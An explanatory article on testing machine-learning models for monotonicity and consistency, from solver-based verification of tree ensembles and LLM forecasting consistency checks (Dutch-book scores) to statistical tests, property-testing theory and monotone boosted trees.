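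Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete even if no tree is more than four splits deep. Chandra and colleagues nevertheless handled ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, most of them within about an hour and a half. They compared the SMT solver Z3 with Gurobi, which solves mixed-integer linear programs, where some of the unknowns in a set of linear inequalities have to be whole numbers. On a model with 22 features, Gurobi found glitches in 12 features and proved that the other 10 had none above the chosen α, averaging 29 seconds per feature. Z3 didn't finish any of them within 5,000 seconds. Kumar's 480-second proof used Z3, so a different solver might have been faster there too.

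### Measuring how much of the input space is affected

A single violation from a solver doesn't show whether the fault covers a strip 5 m wide or half the input space. Two recent methods for tree ensembles measure how large the fault is. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) starts from the confidence-based definition of fairness by Athavale and colleagues and estimates the share of confident predictions that violate it. The solver looks for pairs of boxes that contain violations, and it gives a lower and an upper limit on the share even if the user stops it early.

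Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count boxes instead. A box is sensitive to a feature if changing only that feature can lead to another box whose score differs by more than a chosen gap. The loan tree's one contract threshold and two income thresholds create six boxes. If any change in the loan counts, the four boxes with incomes under 50 are sensitive to contract length.

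Their tool, XCount, estimates the number of sensitive boxes without listing them all. In the experiments, they set it to give an estimate within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability. They ran it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees, with a half-hour limit for each. XCount solved 1,552, and the next-best tool solved 721. Counting is evidently harder than finding one violation, since XCount left more than half of these fairly small problems unsolved.

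Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of its input space. But a model could meet that limit and still treat a large share of real applicants inconsistently, because a box counts the same whether it contains half of all applicants or none. The paper also describes an earlier method that searches for sensitive pairs close to the actual data. This is closer to what a regulator would want to know, but the method finds individual pairs and doesn't count them.

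## Consistency tests for language models

The models in the proofs above take a handful of numbers as input, while language models take text. People ask language models questions whose answers nobody can check yet, such as who will win an election. Properties that compare several runs suit these questions well, because two answers can contradict each other even if nobody can check either one.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50%. The model should put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. If the second number is lower, at least one forecast is wrong, and a tester can know this before the first match. The property is a form of monotonicity with k = 2, but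 the order comes from logic, since an event must be at least as likely as any event that implies it.

### Why solvers don't carry over

In the loan tree's formula, `contract1 <= contract2` compares two numbers. A text contains no variable that measures how serious a criminal record is, so a tester usually can't write the precondition as an inequality. Language models are also far too large for a solver, since even a mid-sized one has tens of billions of weights. Many commercial models only accept queries.

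Testers therefore have to write the inputs themselves, transform existing texts or have another model generate them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, an early toolkit for this. Its "directional expectation tests" change a text in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the detected sentiment more positive. The hotel-review property that Christakis and colleagues later tested is similar.

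Ribeiro and colleagues added insults to texts and counted a failure only if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. As of 2019, Microsoft's commercial sentiment service failed 0.8% of these tests, Amazon's failed 5.0% and Google's failed 34.6%. Microsoft's service did much worse with compliments, which lowered its score in 12.6% of tests.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues chose three kinds of decision that are hard to grade. The first was evaluating chess positions. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating shouldn't change. The rating also shouldn't change when a player makes the only legal move.

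"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting, and GPT-3.5-turbo on legal decisions. In one forecasting test, the models predict the men's 100-metre record by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The predicted times should never increase from one year to the next, because the record can only stay the same or fall. In the legal test, the model decides whether to grant a suspect bail, then decides again after the suspect's criminal record is altered. A suspect who is denied bail should not be granted it if their record were worse.

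| Check | Model | Monotonicity? | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror the board | Leela | no | 0.6% |
| Play the only legal move | Leela | no | 0.05% |
| Ask about the opposite event | GPT-4 | no | 10.9% |
| Rephrase the question | GPT-4 | no | 12.5% |
| Ask about later years | GPT-4 | yes | 16.0% |
| Apply Bayes' rule to four forecasts | GPT-4 | no | 58.8% |
| Make the criminal record worse | GPT-3.5-turbo | yes | 5% |

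The chess rows count ratings that differ by more than 0.25. The forecasting rows count scores above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than GPT-4 on every forecasting check, with a rate of 42.0% on the later-years check. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are only of historical interest.

The forecasting rates are also hard to compare with one another. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the discrepancy, so a discrepancy of just over 0.04 exceeds the 0.2 threshold. The score for later years is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the years, and 1 means the right order. If a model puts its forecasts for the first three years in reverse order and gets the last two right, ρ is 0.6 and the score is 0.2, which doesn't count as a violation. The 16.0% therefore leaves out many sets of forecasts that break the property.

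The bail test covered 1,560 cases, with ten altered records for each. In 78 cases, the model denied bail but then granted it when the suspect's record was worse. The prompts contained only a few facts about each suspect, such as the number of prior crimes. A tester could treat those facts as features and use verification-based testing, but Fluri and colleagues altered the records directly.

Other search methods can find inconsistencies where a solver can't. For chess, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest inconsistencies, combines and alters them, and repeats. It found rating differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.05% of random ones. They also tested a model that judges human-rights cases. Rephrasing a random fact rarely changed its verdict, but rephrasing the fact the model weighted most reversed half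 of its "no violation" verdicts.

### Inconsistency as a bettor's profit

Results from different checks are hard to add up when each check has its own score. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures every inconsistency in the same unit, the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which a model forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so these forecasts violate monotonicity. If each forecast is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens, a bettor can buy the "at least 1%" ticket for $0.40 and sell the "at least 5%" ticket for $0.50, which leaves $0.10.

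| Result | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5% or more | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Wins by 1% to under 5% | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Anything else | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The bettor makes at least $0.10 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when it fits some probability distribution.

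At fixed prices, the bettor could repeat this trade forever, so a useful score needs a limit. Paleka and colleagues assume a bookmaker who moves the price as the bettor trades. Moving an event's price from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The bettor's best plan here is to move both prices to the same value, about 0.45. For forecasts a and b, the guaranteed profit is then

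V = −2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

Paleka and colleagues derive this formula for two wordings of the same question. It also applies to the election example, because the additional possible result, a win by 1% to under 5%, only pays the bettor more. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, V is about 0.0102, just above the 0.01 threshold at which they count a violation.

The same gap gives a higher score when the forecasts are near 0 or 1. If the forecasts were 1% and 11% instead of 40% and 50%, V would be about 0.057, more than five times as high. That seems right, since someone insuring against an event cares a lot whether its chance is 1% or 11%.

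### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. They ran ten kinds of check on forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then correlated the bettor's profit with the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

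| Measure | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| One event implies another (monotonicity) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row is the researchers' own comparison, and it weakens the case for using this score as a substitute for accuracy. The ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. The checks on conditional probability did much better. They require Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) to equal Pr(P and Q), which may be harder to satisfy without understanding well how the events are related. But the researchers tested few forecasters, and picking the best of ten checks after seeing the results tends to overstate how well it predicts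 accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the profit a bettor could make from their inconsistencies on some checks. This made the forecasts more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

### Tests on recent models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four ranges and their combinations make 14 events. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, they asked about each event in a separate session. They collected 365,100 answers in total, including those from the variations described below.

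They cap the bettor's total stake at $1. In the election example, the bettor could then trade only half a ticket of each kind, for a guaranteed profit of $0.05. This profit also corresponds to the smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction, which here is moving each forecast by 5 percentage points, to 45%.

The average profit ranged from $0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so the best model's forecasts were typically within a fraction of a percentage point of a consistent set, while the worst model's were about 20 points away. The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

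In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, the profit depended heavily on the prompt. Adding an irrelevant remark could raise it about tenfold. One of the most damaging remarks was that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt, however, reduced the profit almost to zero.

This may explain the apparent conflict between their result and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which reports that most models did very well on monotonicity, for example by not giving Bitcoin a higher chance of exceeding $220,000 than $200,000. Those forecasts were for outcomes of the same event, which a model can easily reconcile if it sees them together. A tester should ask questions the way users will. If different customers ask about different thresholds in separate chats, a good result from one long prompt is weak evidence of the answers they will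 get.

*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released models that give probabilities as answers to questions about a text, such as whether a customer wants a refund. The benchmark has 50 relations, each tested on 24 cases. Three of the relations are forms of monotonicity, one of which requires that "more than 5" never be more probable than "more than 3".

The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100 for consistency. A dummy model that always gives every possible answer the same probability scored higher, at 89.4. It passes the monotonicity tests because it answers 50% at every threshold, but it fails some tests in which the number of options changes. For example, if the tester merges two of a question's four options, the merged option should get half the probability, but the dummy model gives it a third.

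Each of Feng's tests allows deviations of up to 0.05 from the exact rule. Without this tolerance, a monotonicity test would only need to compare neighbouring thresholds. With it, three successive steps of 0.04 in the wrong direction would each pass such a comparison, although together they amount to 0.12. Feng's test catches this by comparing every pair of thresholds.

### Rewrites that change the meaning

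A tester who raises an applicant's income in a table can be sure that the second applicant earns more, but a rewritten sentence may not mean what the tester intended. To measure how often this matters, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. Of about 560,000 tests, 18% failed. Three of the relations resemble monotonicity, requiring sentiment to become stronger when the tester adds exclamation marks, emphatic adverbs or capital letters. Between 13% and 21% of those tests failed.

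The researchers then read more than 900 of the failures and judged only 62% to be real faults. Bad rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. One changed "What is the capital of Chile?" to ask about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model couldn't reasonably be expected to understand. Other false alarms came from the program that compared the answers. For example, it treated "son" and "successor" as different answers to a question about how Charles I and Charles II were related, although both are correct. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool used in the study, reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

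The researchers checked three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of failure counted as much as common ones. Multiplying 18% by 62% therefore doesn't show that 11% of all tests revealed real faults.

Repeating a failed test doesn't identify bad rewrites. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times. Of the tests that had found real faults, 21% failed all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad rewrites. Rerunning a test doesn't correct a bad rewrite, so a tester who keeps only the most repeatable failures will end up with a larger share of these false alarms.

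The rewrites need checking, preferably before the model answers, so that its answers can't influence which rewrites are accepted. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand. Paleka and colleagues had a language model reject sets of questions that didn't have the intended logical relation. Feng finalized the reviewed rewrites in advance and gave every model the same ones. Where possible, changing only a number is safer still, because winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1% however the question is worded.

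### When the same question gets different answers

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Suppose a model grants bail in 30% of runs on a suspect's original record and in 20% of runs on a worse one. It treats the worse record more harshly, as it should. But if a tester runs each prompt once, there is a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) that the model will deny bail on the original record and grant it on the worse one.

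The requirement must therefore be that the probability of bail on the worse record does not exceed the probability on the original. This is no longer a k-safety property, because a model that meets the requirement can still produce any finite set of answers by chance. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) develops a logic for such requirements, which replaces "for all runs" with averages and other measures over runs, and estimates these by sampling the system as a black box.

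For bail, the tester can run each prompt n times and compare the two shares with a standard statistical test:

```
a = share of the n runs that grant bail on the original record
b = share of the n runs that grant bail on the worse record
m = (a + b) / 2
z = (b - a) / sqrt(2 * m * (1 - m) / n)
report a violation if z > 1.645
```

If the model meets the requirement, this test reports a violation at most about 5% of the time. If a is 40% and b is 55%, 20 runs of each prompt give a z of 0.95, which is inconclusive. With 100 runs of each, z is 2.12, which is enough to report a violation. If the model can also answer "undecided", the tester compares the share of runs with answers at or above each level.

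The formula is an approximation that works poorly for small samples. Hoeffding's inequality, which Ahmadian and Torfah use, avoids the approximation and also covers numerical outputs between 0 and 1. If the model meets the requirement, the chance that b exceeds a by t or more is at most e^(−nt²). For the same gap of 15 percentage points, the tester would need 134 runs of each prompt to get this bound below 5%, compared with about 60 for the z test.

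A tester who checks 1,000 pairs this way should expect up to 50 false reports, so any pair that fails needs a second test with new runs. Recalculating z after every run and stopping as soon as it passes 1.645 produces more false reports, because each recalculation is another opportunity to pass the threshold by chance. Sequential probability ratio tests let a tester stop early without this problem.

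Testing 1,000 pairs of prompts with 100 runs per prompt takes 200,000 calls to the model, so it makes sense to measure the model's randomness first. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words, and the answers differed strongly in 6% of cases. With four different wordings, they differed strongly in about 30%, so chance explained only a small part of the inconsistency. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five runs. Results were less stable in Cho and colleagues' tests, where 38% of the failures occurred in at most half of the ten runs.

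Testers of games can reduce the noise by using the same random seeds for both sides, but users of commercial language models often can't set a seed. For example, Andrews and Sarkar couldn't set one for the Claude models.

Comparing probabilities also misses random disagreement between runs on the same prompt. A suspect gets a single decision, so a model that grants bail on the same record in 40% of runs treats identical suspects differently, even if a worse record always lowers the chance of bail. Fluri and colleagues consider it fair to count random contradictions as inconsistencies when the stakes are high. A tester who agrees should report disagreement between identical prompts separately.

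## What a violation shows, and what a clean test run shows

A testing tool runs the model on a pair of inputs before reporting a violation, so the model does break the property as written. Whether that matters depends on the property.

In one experiment with MLCheck, Sharma and colleagues trained image classifiers to read any digit as a 4 (or, in other runs, a 5) if a few pixels in the corner had a certain colour. They tested the property that this attack always works, meaning that the model predicts the target digit for every image with those pixels. A violation is good news here, because it is an image on which the attack fails. But one violation shows only that the attack doesn't always work, and an attack that works on 99% of images is still dangerous.

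### Pairs that never occur

Sharma and colleagues tested fairness on the census data set Adult with pairs of records that differed only in sex. Adult also has a "relationship" feature, whose values include husband and wife. If the first record in a pair describes a husband, the second describes a woman who is still listed as "husband", a combination that hardly any real record has. A model could treat her strangely without affecting anyone in the census. MLCheck's option for limiting counterexamples was off, so the published counts may include such pairs. A tester could avoid them by changing "husband" to "wife" along with the sex.

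Even a realistic pair doesn't show how many people a fault affects. To find out, a tester can take real applicants one at a time and vary only the feature being tested. Among the bank's five applicants, the one with an income of 39 and a contract of 11 gets a "medium" loan but would get a "high" one with a contract of 9. The other four never get a smaller loan for a longer contract, so the fault affects one applicant in five. Checking 1,000 past applicants at 20 contract lengths each would take 20,000 calls to the model.

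### Features that move together

Suppose a model scores a person's risk of reoffending as twice their number of offences minus their number of felonies, where every felony also counts as an offence.

| | Offences | Felonies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| After committing another felony | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Only the felony count raised | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The model violates weak monotonicity in the number of felonies, because raising that number alone lowers the score from 5 to 4. But nobody can lower their score by committing a felony, since that also raises their number of offences.

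The violation is still meaningful. The last row describes a possible person who has committed as many offences as the person in the first row, but more serious ones, and who gets a lower score. A court that compares defendants should worry about this. Someone who only wants to know how a person's score changes over time can test a different property, in which both counts rise together.

### Should a larger request make approval less likely?

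For the GermanCredit data, Christakis and colleagues require that asking for a larger loan never makes approval more likely. Their decision tree broke this rule in about 2% of tests.

The rule makes sense because a larger debt is harder to repay, and anyone who can repay 4,800 can repay 2,400. If a model breaks the rule, an applicant the bank has turned down may be able to get approval by asking for more, which also increases the bank's loss if they default.

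The case against it is that increasing the loan while holding the other features fixed also increases the applicant's implied income. GermanCredit records the length of the loan and the monthly instalment as a percentage of disposable income, but not the income itself. Ignoring interest, a loan of 2,400 over 24 months costs 100 a month. If that is 10% of the applicant's disposable income, they have 1,000 a month. If the loan doubles and everything else recorded stays the same, the instalment is 200 a month and still 10% of disposable income, so this applicant must have 2,000 a month. A bank could reasonably prefer the richer applicant, even though they want to borrow more.

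This is a good objection to the rule as written, but a tester can fix the rule by doubling the instalment percentage along with the loan, which keeps income the same. Most of the tree's violations would probably remain under the corrected rule. In the tests that changed only the instalment percentage, the tree never produced a violation in either direction, most likely because it hardly uses that feature. If so, changing the percentage along with the loan would make little difference to its predictions.

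Lenders may also refuse very small loans because the paperwork costs more than the interest brings in. That could justify rejecting a small request, but not a higher estimate of the applicant's credit risk, which these models are supposed to predict.

### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose a tester draws pairs of inputs at random, and a share p of all the pairs they could draw, weighted by how likely each is, violates the property. The probability that N independent tests all miss is

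(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−pN)

The right-hand side equals 5% when pN = ln 20, which is about 3. So if p were 3/N or more, a clean run would have a probability of at most about 5%. After a clean run, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N. This limit is 0.3% for 1,000 tests and 0.06% for 5,000.

To test the loan tree for weak monotonicity in contract length, the tester draws an income uniformly from 0 to 100 and two whole-number contract lengths independently and uniformly from 0 to 19, then puts the shorter contract first. The pair is a violation if the income is from 30 to under 50 (20% probability) and exactly one of the contracts is under 10 (50% probability), so the probability p that a test finds a violation is 0.1. The tester needs ten tests on average to find a violation, and the probability that 29 tests all miss is less than 5%.

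If the tree's income threshold is lowered from 50 to 30.1, only incomes from 30 to under 30.1 still cause violations, so p falls to 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The probability that 1,000 tests all miss is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. A tester would need about 6,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding a violation. A program that compares the tree's leaves finds the fault just as quickly as before, because the width of the income range doesn't affect the comparison.

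Real models have faults this rare. The COMPAS network broke the rule about additional prior offences in about one test in 10,000, so a run of 5,000 tests also has a 61% chance of finding no violation.

The limit on p applies only to pairs drawn in the same way. Suppose the tester starts from the bank's five applicants and lengthens their contracts by 1 to 10. The original loan tree will pass every test, because the only applicant in the faulty income range already has a contract of 11, and a longer one changes nothing. If the tester shortens the contracts instead and discards negative lengths, 9 of the 37 possible tests are violations.

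Reusing the same people has a similar effect. Suppose a tester runs 5,000 tests on 200 people, about 25 per person. A clean run supports the 0.06% limit for pairs made from those 200 people. It is much weaker evidence about future applicants, because the tester has seen only 200 independent examples. Even if the tester tried every possible change on all 200 and found no violations, the limit on the share of future applicants with a violation would be 3/200, or 1.5%.

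The formula also assumes independent tests. Adaptive random testing picks each pair for its distance from earlier ones, and a solver doesn't sample at random, so 1,000 candidates from MLCheck that show no violation don't justify a limit of 0.3%. Sharma and colleagues wrote their own adaptive random tester for the trigger experiment. In the 16 cases where they had added 10,000 images with the trigger to the training data, this tester found no violations in 20 runs per case. MLCheck with a neural surrogate found a violation in every run.

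### What monotonicity testers guarantee

Theoretical computer scientists have worked out how few tests are enough in a simplified setting, where the model takes n yes-or-no answers and returns 1 or 0. An example is a loan form with 100 questions on which every "yes" should help the applicant. The model is monotone if changing answers from no to yes never turns an approval into a rejection. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to test.

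No tester can reliably detect one wrong output among 10³⁰ with a reasonable number of queries. A monotonicity tester is therefore only required to reject functions that are "ε-far" from monotone, meaning that at least a fraction ε of their outputs would have to change to make them monotone. It must reject these functions, and accept monotone ones, with a probability of at least 2/3 in each case. Repeating the test can raise both probabilities. If a function is not monotone but is closer than ε, the tester may accept or reject it.

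The oldest method, the edge tester, picks a random form and a random question, changes the answer to that question, and compares the two outputs. If the function is ε-far from monotone and the form has n questions, at least ε/n of these pairs are violations. *Quantum Copy Complexity of Testing Monotonicity and Other Properties* (Naik, 2026) uses this result. Together with the limit of 3/N, it implies that after N clean tests, ε is below 3n/N with 95% confidence. For the form with 100 questions, 3,000 clean tests mean, with the same confidence, that changing fewer than 10% of the outputs would make the model monotone.

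The number of queries the edge tester needs grows in proportion to n. *On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems* (Khot, Minzer and Safra, 2015) reduced this to roughly √n with a path tester, which changes several answers in the same direction at once. The path tester picks the number of changes from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about √n.

For example, a model might approve an application exactly when the answer to one particular question is no. The edge tester picks that question once in 100 tests, while a tester who changes ten answers from no to yes includes it in about one test in ten. Changing far more answers could make violations harder to find, because the second form would have unusually many yeses, and a model might approve every such form even if it has faults elsewhere.

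Ignoring constants and logarithms, the path tester needs √n/ε² queries and the edge tester needs n/ε, so the path tester needs fewer only when ε is larger than 1/√n. With 100 questions and ε = 0.1, both formulas give 1,000 queries.

For large n, no other method can do much better than the path tester. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* that for any c > 0, testers need at least on the order of n^(0.5−c) queries, even if they choose each query after seeing the previous answers. The best earlier lower bound for such testers was about n^(1/3). The proof uses functions that split the forms into a huge number of regions and hide one important question. A tester can detect that question's effect only by comparing two forms in the same region that answer it differently. Changing many more than √n answers usually takes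 a form out of its region, so each query can check only a small share of the questions.

The functions in that result get closer to monotone as c shrinks, so it left open whether a much faster tester might exist for functions that are, say, 0.1% away from monotone. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (Minzer, 2025) closed this gap with a method for turning slightly non-monotone functions into ones that are a fixed distance from monotone. The number of queries needed at that fixed distance grows as n to a power that approaches 1/2.

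All these query counts assume that every form is equally likely. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testable Testing* that similar counts hold if the features are independent, but that testing under an unknown distribution takes exponentially many queries in n. Just checking whether the inputs are uniform also takes exponentially many samples. They also let the tester abstain when the inputs don't fit its assumptions, but prove that monotonicity testing still takes a number of queries exponential in about n^(1/4). The answers on real loan forms depend on one another, so the fast testers' guarantee doesn't cover real applicants.

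Testers also need to choose their own inputs. According to Naik, a tester who gets only random forms and the model's decisions on them needs a number of forms exponential in √n/ε. With 100 answers per form, fewer than one in a trillion random pairs is comparable, meaning that one form has every yes the other has. An auditor's job is therefore far harder if the bank provides a log of past decisions but no access to the model.

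### Passing because nothing changes

Of the six properties that no COMPAS or GermanCredit model violated, four concern features that almost never affected the predictions. Christakis and colleagues don't name the four, but the other two must be the properties about being a reoffender and about the instalment percentage, because the mirrored tests found violations for them.

These passes are vacuous. A model that ignores the instalment percentage can't respond to it in the wrong direction, so it satisfies the property. But the pass is no evidence that the model has learned that heavier instalments are riskier. It also doesn't reliably predict whether the next version will pass, because the model may start using the feature after retraining.

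A tester can detect vacuous passes by counting how often the two predictions differ. If they differ in only 2 of 5,000 clean tests, there would be a 25% chance of both differences being in the right direction even if half of all differences were in the wrong one. If they differ in 2,000 tests, always in the right direction, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of differences are in the wrong direction.

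Counting only the tests that could have failed can make a small number of violations look more serious. In the MNIST test with blurred digits, Christakis and colleagues found an average of 15.6 violations in 5,000 tests, or 0.3%. But a test can fail only if the model misclassifies the sharp digit, which happens about 2% of the time. Only about 100 tests could therefore have produced a violation, and about one in six of them did.

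### When the solver finds nothing on a surrogate

An answer of "unsatisfiable" on a surrogate proves that the surrogate satisfies the property, but proves nothing about the model. Any pair that violates the property in the model must then include at least one input on which the two disagree, so a tester can estimate a limit on the model's violation rate by comparing them on new random inputs. If they agree on 1,000 new inputs, drawn in the same way as the inputs in the test pairs, the tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.3% of inputs, and so that fewer than 0.6% of pairs are violations. Testing 500 random pairs directly takes the same 1,000 calls to the model and, if all 500 pass, gives the same limit (3/500, or 0.6%). The surrogate is useful for finding violations, but when it finds none, the proof adds nothing to what random testing could have shown.

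### Why violation counts don't rank models

Sharma and colleagues used MLCheck, with both kinds of surrogate, to test two learning algorithms designed to produce fair models. The table shows the average number of fairness violations.

| Data | Algorithm | Tree surrogate | Neural surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Fair-Aware1 | 0.00 | 19.89 |
| Credit | Fair-Aware2 | 120.87 | 0.00 |
| Adult | Fair-Aware1 | 0.00 | 5.70 |
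| Adult | Fair-Aware2 | 80.91 | 1.25 |

Fair-Aware1 looks perfectly fair and Fair-Aware2 looks much worse when tested with the tree surrogate, but with the neural surrogate Fair-Aware2 has fewer violations than Fair-Aware1 on both data sets. On Credit, each surrogate found no violations in a model that the other showed to be unfair.

Even a complete count of violations can mislead about how much of a model needs repair. Suppose a form has ten yes-or-no questions, and each yes should count in the applicant's favor. A model that approves only the applicant who answers no to every question has 1,023 violating pairs, because it rejects every other form and all of them are better. Changing that one approval to a rejection repairs the model. A model that approves exactly when the first answer is no has 19,683 violating pairs, about 19 times as many, but repairing it takes 512 changes.

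A better measure is the largest number of violating pairs, no two of which share an input. Minzer cites a proof that, for functions with yes-or-no features and outputs, this number equals the smallest number of outputs that would have to change to make the function monotone. It is 1 for the first model and 512 for the second. If a tool reports many variations on one violation and they all share an input, the ordinary count rises but this number does not.

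Naik and colleagues, who built the region counter XCount, compared tree ensembles trained on Adult with different amounts of regularization, a penalty that discourages complicated trees. Each ensemble divides the input space into boxes at its own thresholds, so an ensemble with more thresholds has more boxes to count. To make the counts comparable, the researchers divided the space at the thresholds of all the ensembles and counted each one's sensitive boxes on this common grid. Stronger regularization reduced the number of sensitive boxes but hardly affected predictive performance.

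## Using violations to train better models

A violation doesn't show which of its two predictions is wrong, and retraining the model to correct one may change other predictions. In the loan tree example, suppose the bank adds the applicant with an income of 30 and a contract of 9 to its training data, labeled "medium" instead of "high". The new tree would probably classify that applicant correctly, but it might still predict "high" for someone with a contract of 8.

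Developers therefore rarely correct one pair at a time. They can keep feeding violations into training, restrict training so that the resulting model can't have any, choose a model whose structure rules them out, or correct each prediction before anyone uses it.

### Starting games where the policy failed

Feeding violations back into training is easier in LunarLander than in lending because nobody has to label them. The policy learns by playing, so a developer only has to choose the state each game starts from.

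Christakis and colleagues changed PPO, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, so that some training games started from states that had exposed a violation of their 20-game property. After every five rounds of play, the algorithm tested the policy and added new failures to a pool. It favoured recent failures but kept older ones so that the policy wouldn't lose what it had learned from them. The share of games starting from the pool grew later in training, when the policy could already land fairly well.

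They trained ten policies this way and ten normally, and saved and tested each policy every 10,000 time steps. They then picked the saved version with the fewest violations and the one with the highest reward from each run. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

| Version | Measure | Normal | Guided | Runs in which guided training did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest violations | Violations | 16.7 | 10.9 | 8, with 2 ties |
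| Fewest violations | Reward | 176.6 | 192.7 | 5, with 1 tie |
| Highest reward | Violations | 22.7 | 18.4 | 7 |
| Highest reward | Reward | 206.7 | 229.1 | 9 |

If guided training made no difference, it would win each untied comparison with a probability of 50%. The probability of eight wins out of eight would then be 0.4%, and of nine or more out of ten about 1%. Ten runs are enough to show that guided training can produce policies with fewer violations, and policies with higher rewards, in this game. But seven or more wins out of ten would happen by chance 17% of the time, so there is no firm evidence that the highest-reward policy, which a developer would normally keep, has fewer violations.

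Ten runs are much weaker evidence of the size of the effect. In one normal run, the version with the fewest violations had a reward of 15, compared with 220 in the matching guided run. Without that pair, normal training would have the higher average reward in the second row.

The study also can't show why guided training helped. Its games started from more varied positions, which might improve a policy even if it had never failed from those positions. A third group of runs, starting from similar positions chosen without regard to failures, would have tested this.

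In a second study, with three games and six random seeds, Enişer measured how few violations guided training could reach without falling below the best reward from normal training. In Highway, a driving game, guided training reduced violations without lowering reward. In LunarLander, it reduced them only among policies with up to 3% less reward, which fits the unconvincing seven out of ten. In BipedalWalker, it didn't help. Enişer discarded guided runs that never reached the reference reward, so the comparison, if anything, favours guided training. No single group of settings worked well for all three games.

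### How boosted trees stay monotone

Retraining on violations at best makes them rarer, but libraries for boosted trees can prevent monotonicity violations during training. In XGBoost, this takes one parameter, according to the documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*. Setting it to `(1, 0)` prevents the score from falling as the first feature increases and leaves the second feature unconstrained.

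While growing a tree, the library rejects any split on a constrained feature that would put the two sides in the wrong order. This check isn't enough, because later splits can undo the order. For example, a bank might score loans as no = 0, medium = 1 and high = 2, and train a tree on thousands of applicants. The first split, at a contract of 10, might give averages of 0.6 for short contracts and 1.4 for long ones, which is the right order. If the tree then splits both sides by income, it can still end up like the loan tree, with a leaf of 2 on the short side and a leaf of 1 on the long side.

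The library therefore passes limits down the tree. LightGBM's original method sets the limit at the midpoint between the two sides' values, here 1. Every later leaf on the short side must be at or below this limit, and those on the long side must be at or above it. This rules out the "high" leaf for short contracts, however the tree splits on income. Since every tree in the ensemble is monotone, so is their sum. If the code is correct, the model is monotone on all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

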